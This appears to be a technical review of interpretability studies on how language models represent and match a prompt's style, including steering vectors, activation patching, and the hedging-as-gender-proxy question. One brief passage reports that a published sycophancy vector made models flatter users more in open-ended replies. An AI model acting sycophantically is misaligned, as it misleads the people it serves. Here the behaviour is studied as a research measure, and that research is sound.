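The probe for hedging was already 96.2% accurate after the first layer, but counting words like "maybe" would also separate most of the requests. The hedged versions also tend to be longer, and the study reports no control for length. If each rewritten request appeared with both a man's and a woman's name, randomly splitting the data could have put near-copies in both the training and test sets, which would raise the accuracy for hedging and lower it for names.

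Every probe was at chance at layer 0, which holds the tokens' representations before any processing. This is odd, since the researchers describe averaging the activations over tokens. An average that includes "maybe" and "perhaps" should differ from one that doesn't, so a probe should beat chance. One possible explanation is that the activations came from a single closing token that was the same in every prompt.

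The names had virtually no effect on the replies, although a probe could partly tell men's names from women's.

### Style vectors

The usual way to change a model's style from the inside is to add a steering vector to its activations. The simplest kind is a difference of means. For $n$ pairs of twin prompts, with $h(x_c)$ and $h(x_s)$ as the activations for the sloppy and careful twin at one layer,

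$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_c^{(i)}) - h(x_s^{(i)})\right].$$

Anything the twins share, such as their topic, largely cancels out. Adding $\lambda v$ to the activations should make the text more casual, and $\lambda$ controls how strong the effect is.

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice the effect of steering. They made vectors for six emotions from about 54,000 labeled Reddit comments, taking the average activations for the target emotion and subtracting the average for the other categories. They added each vector at every layer of a version of Llama 3 while it generated text, and 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings of the output.

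A steering strength of about 0.15 reliably intensified the target emotion and kept the text understandable. The effect was largest for disgust and fear, where strength explained 62% and 54% of the variation in ratings not due to other factors in the analysis, compared with 4% for surprise. More examples don't seem to guarantee a better vector, since surprise had 5,839 comments and disgust only 881. The correlation between people's ratings of text quality and a model's averaged 0.78 but ranged from 0.16 to 0.99, so a model's ratings can't always safely replace people's.

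These vectors cover emotional tone, not formality or dialect. Frightened and joyful comments also differ in subject. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) is closer to the style associations discussed here. It looks for internal features that respond to informal language, then strengthens or weakens them while a model completes sentences such as "I think that..." in nine languages.

Both studies change the activations while the model is writing. This tests whether a direction controls output style, but a model could have such a direction and never use it to match the user's style. To test the link, the experimenter has to change the model's representation of the prompt and stop intervening before the model starts writing.

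### Changing the prompt's activations

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Van Koevering and Field ran Llama on a hedged request, replaced the activations at one layer with those from the direct version, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. The divergence was between about 6.4 and 6.6 nats in the first eight layers and fell to 5.4 by layer 22. They conclude that the early layers matter most for the effect of hedging.

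The experiment doesn't show this, because replacing all of a layer's activations replaces everything the model represents there, including content and length. In the earliest layers, this is almost the same as giving the model the other prompt. The KL divergence also doesn't measure which way the style changed, so it could be just as large if the reply became more formal, less formal or meaningless. A value of 6.4 nats means the probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 600, which is a lot for two requests for the same email. The patch may have disrupted the model, since the tokens of differently worded prompts don't line up. The divergence between the two unpatched runs would be a useful baseline.

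The better approach is to change only the style direction. Let $\hat v$ be the style vector scaled to length 1, and let $a_c$ and $a_s$ be the average values of $\hat v^\top h$ over the tokens of the sloppy and careful prompts. For every token of the careful prompt, replace $h$ with

$$h' = h + (a_c - a_s)\,\hat v.$$

The careful prompt now has the sloppy prompt's average value along the style direction and is otherwise unchanged. *Causal Tongue-Tie* uses a similar one-dimensional patch to test whether changing a single number flips a model's yes-or-no answer.

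Suppose 30% of the places where a contraction could appear contain one in replies to sloppy prompts, compared with 10% in replies to careful prompts. If the patch raises the figure for careful prompts to 22%, it has reproduced

$$\frac{0.22 - 0.10}{0.30 - 0.10} = 60\%$$

of the effect of the prompt's style. A random direction of the same length should leave the figure near 10%. The reverse patch, from careful to sloppy, should lower the figure for sloppy prompts. The experimenter should estimate the vector from other twins, measure the length of the replies as well, and check that the answers still contain the same facts.

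If the patch doesn't change the reply's style, the link may still exist. The model may also represent style in other directions, or the reply's tokens may have picked up the information in layers below the patched one. Repeating the patch at several layers at once would help.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) applied a similar sequence of tests to a behavior unrelated to style. In a Llama model, a probe predicted the behavior with 87% accuracy before the model began to write. Adding the direction raised the behavior from 0% to 86% of replies, and removing it cut the natural rate by more than half. A random direction of equal size had no effect.

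Van Koevering and Field's own steering test was less complete. They added the hedging direction at layer 5 during generation and read the output. A moderate push toward hedging produced phrases like "I'm not sure if" and "I think you're probably". An equal push toward directness produced text full of brackets and place names rather than crisp business prose, and doubling either push produced repeated words. The direction clearly affects hedging in the output, but the test doesn't show that changing it in the prompt would make a reply more formal.

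### Does hedging stand in for gender?

Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use these features as a proxy for gender and write stereotyped replies as a result. On this account, hedges lead the model to represent the user as a woman, and that representation makes the reply plainer.

The evidence for this is that the probes for hedging and for names both work best at layer 5. The abstract describes the two as encoded in "the same representational space", but the paper's own analysis suggests "largely orthogonal subspaces", meaning that they use mostly unrelated directions. Either way, a shared layer is weak evidence of a link, because a layer has thousands of directions and can hold information about hedging and gender without connecting them.

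The experiment with names counts against the proxy account. Women's names did not make replies plainer, as they should have if representing the user as a woman had that effect. The names may have been too weak a signal, or the model may have treated the name as belonging to a letter's sender rather than to the user. But the result gives no reason to include gender in the explanation, and ordinary style matching explains the plainer replies without it.

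*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) finds, both by asking models and by probing them, that they struggle to infer users' demographic groups from conversations. The topic of a conversation can affect the answer directly. For instance, talking about pets made models more likely to recommend seeing a doctor. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) finds that different cues for the same group change a model's behavior in different ways, partly because the cues differ in their linguistic properties. So when hedges in a prompt change the answer, it isn't necessarily because the model inferred the user's gender.

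A direct test would start with prompts in which users state their gender, and find the direction in the model's activations that separates men from women. If the proxy account is right, hedges should move the activations along this direction, and removing it at the prompt's tokens should make the replies to hedged and direct requests more alike. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) shows that a probe's weights can be used to steer a model's representation of the user's group, though when the steering was too strong, the model answered with only the group's name.

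Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, ran a related test on movie recommendations. They gave models pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user dropped hints of race, gender or age, such as mentioning Kwanzaa. They removed the direction associated with a hint using

$$h' = (I - \alpha\,\hat v \hat v^\top)\,h.$$

In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, removing the direction for race lowered the share of recommendations associated with the hinted race by 12.8 percentage points, while removing a random direction changed it by 0.1 points. In Mistral-7B, removing the direction for gender lowered gender-associated recommendations by 16.9 points and left race-associated ones almost unchanged. However, the targeted recommendations fell significantly in only 7 of 18 settings.

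The Qwen result also used $\alpha = 5$, which reverses the direction and makes it four times as strong, whereas $\alpha = 1$ would remove it exactly. The result is therefore partly an effect of steering the model in the opposite direction.

Yan and colleagues don't claim that the models infer a user's identity. The hints in their study also carry subject matter, so a user who mentions Kwanzaa might get films about Black families because of the holiday itself. Hedges call for the same caution because they are always a feature of style but indicate gender only on average.

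### How a successful intervention can mislead

Even if a patch makes replies more casual, the vector may not represent casualness. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen, using multiple-choice questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation.

They made steering vectors from questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A vector meant to push answers from "taboo" toward "expected" worked well on new questions in this format, but it could have been pushing the model toward either the idea of "expected" or the letter C. To find out which, they kept the same vectors and changed what the letters stood for. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the target answer relative to the answer it was supposed to replace, compared with random vectors.

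| Meaning of A, B and C | Push toward the original letter | Push toward the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The vectors mostly followed the letters, though nobody could have noticed this in the original format. The part of each vector that directly affected the choice between letters made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the effect, while the rest kept only 1.0%.

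This result varies by model and task. In another test that also changed the order of the options, the vectors followed an option's meaning more than its letter in Qwen, and on a different set of moral judgments they did so overall. The type of test also matters. A published sycophancy vector appeared not to work on multiple-choice questions, but it made models more sycophantic in open-ended replies.

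A style vector could fail in the same way. Suppose a model tends to answer sloppy questions starting with "yep" and careful ones starting with "Yes". The activations at the last token of the prompt already contain its prediction of that first word. A vector taken from this position may only make "yep" more likely, and the rest of the reply may become casual because the model is continuing a text that starts with "yep". The experiment would then seem to show that the vector represents casual style, even though it represents only one word.

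When Gao, Peng and colleagues took the vector at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, the push toward the letter fell by 98%. Style researchers can similarly take their vector from the middle of the prompt. They can also test it on casual features that were absent from the prompts and replies used to make it. If a vector made from missing capitals also produces contractions and shorter sentences, it probably represents something more general than capitalization.

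### Finding style directions by sampling

A vector made from twin prompts captures only the style that the experimenter chose to vary. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) offer a way to find the styles that a model varies on its own. They have the model answer one prompt 30 times with some randomness, average the activations over each reply, and use principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the replies differ most. To name each direction, they steer the model both ways along it and ask another model for a one-word description of the difference, such as "formality".

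To check the names, they asked people which stylistic controls they would want for each prompt. With Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the directions matched something people had asked for. The figure was 38.4% when the same analysis used embeddings of the text instead of the model's activations, largely because it picked up length and shared vocabulary. The matching was fairly generous, since two labels counted as the same if a language model placed their meanings close enough together. "Formality" would suit many prompts, so it would help to know how a fixed guess of "formality" and "humor" would have scored.

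The method failed on DeepSeek-7B-Chat, where only 35.3% of the directions matched. The model's replies differed mainly in structure and formatting, so the top two directions captured these differences, and the labels were often about format or made no sense. Mallavarapu and Gu suggest that the model mixes style with structure, perhaps because of how its developers trained it. The style directions may also exist further down the list, which they didn't examine. So a failure like this doesn't show that a model lacks a representation of style. They didn't control for length or bullet points on the other models either, and these could account for some of the directions there.

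The method is a useful first step because every reply answers the same prompt, so the directions can't reflect differences in input style. An experimenter could find the directions from 30 replies to the careful bread question, then measure where replies to the sloppy one fall along them. If the sloppy question shifts the replies along the formality direction, that direction is a good candidate for the output end of the link. The experimenter could then patch the prompt's style and see whether the replies shift the same way.

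### From a representation to its training data

Finding the link inside a model doesn't show which text produced it. In the proposed re-pairing experiment, a model trained on shuffled exchanges would still learn to represent the style of a text, because continuing an article by a single author requires this. A probe could detect style equally well in that model and in one trained on the original exchanges, although only one of them might use that information when answering a question.

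Patching could distinguish those two models, but it couldn't show whether a link came from pretraining or post-training. Supervised fine-tuning could teach a model to answer casual requests casually by connecting an existing representation of style to the choice of words in the reply. The finished model might then look the same under patching as one that had learned the whole link from forums during pretraining. Running the same patch on each checkpoint would show when the link appeared, but not which documents produced it.

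Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, connect the two kinds of research by tracing individual parts of a model to training data. They modify influence functions in two ways. They replace the probability of an output with a score $f$ for how well one part of the model does its job, and they restrict the gradients and the Hessian to that part's parameters, $\theta_\text{sub}$.

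The study focused mainly on induction heads, the attention heads that copy earlier patterns. It used four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, whose training data and checkpoints are public. The researchers scored the text from the period of training when the heads form, then retrained the models with up to 10% of that text changed. Removing the highest-scoring samples delayed the heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had no such effect.

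The highest-scoring samples were full of repetition, such as XML and LaTeX markup, database rows and strings of meaningless characters. If a base model matches a prompt's layout by copying, it may therefore have learned to do so mostly from markup and tables, and little from exchanges in which people answer each other in the same style. A search of the corpus for matching questions and answers would miss this source.

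Removing the samples mostly affected how fast the heads formed. Models trained without them eventually reached similar scores, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples in the period. The heads can therefore form without the most influential documents, and the same may be true of a style link.

To apply the method to style, a researcher would first use patching to find the attention heads that carry style from the prompt to the reply. The score $f$ could then be the association score, and $\theta_\text{sub}$ the parameters of those heads. Tests of the method on OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters did not include retraining the models to check the results. The method counts only a document's direct effect on the chosen parameters. If training on a forum thread made an earlier layer detect sloppy writing, and the chosen heads only pass that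 information on, the method would give the thread a low score even though the link depends on it.
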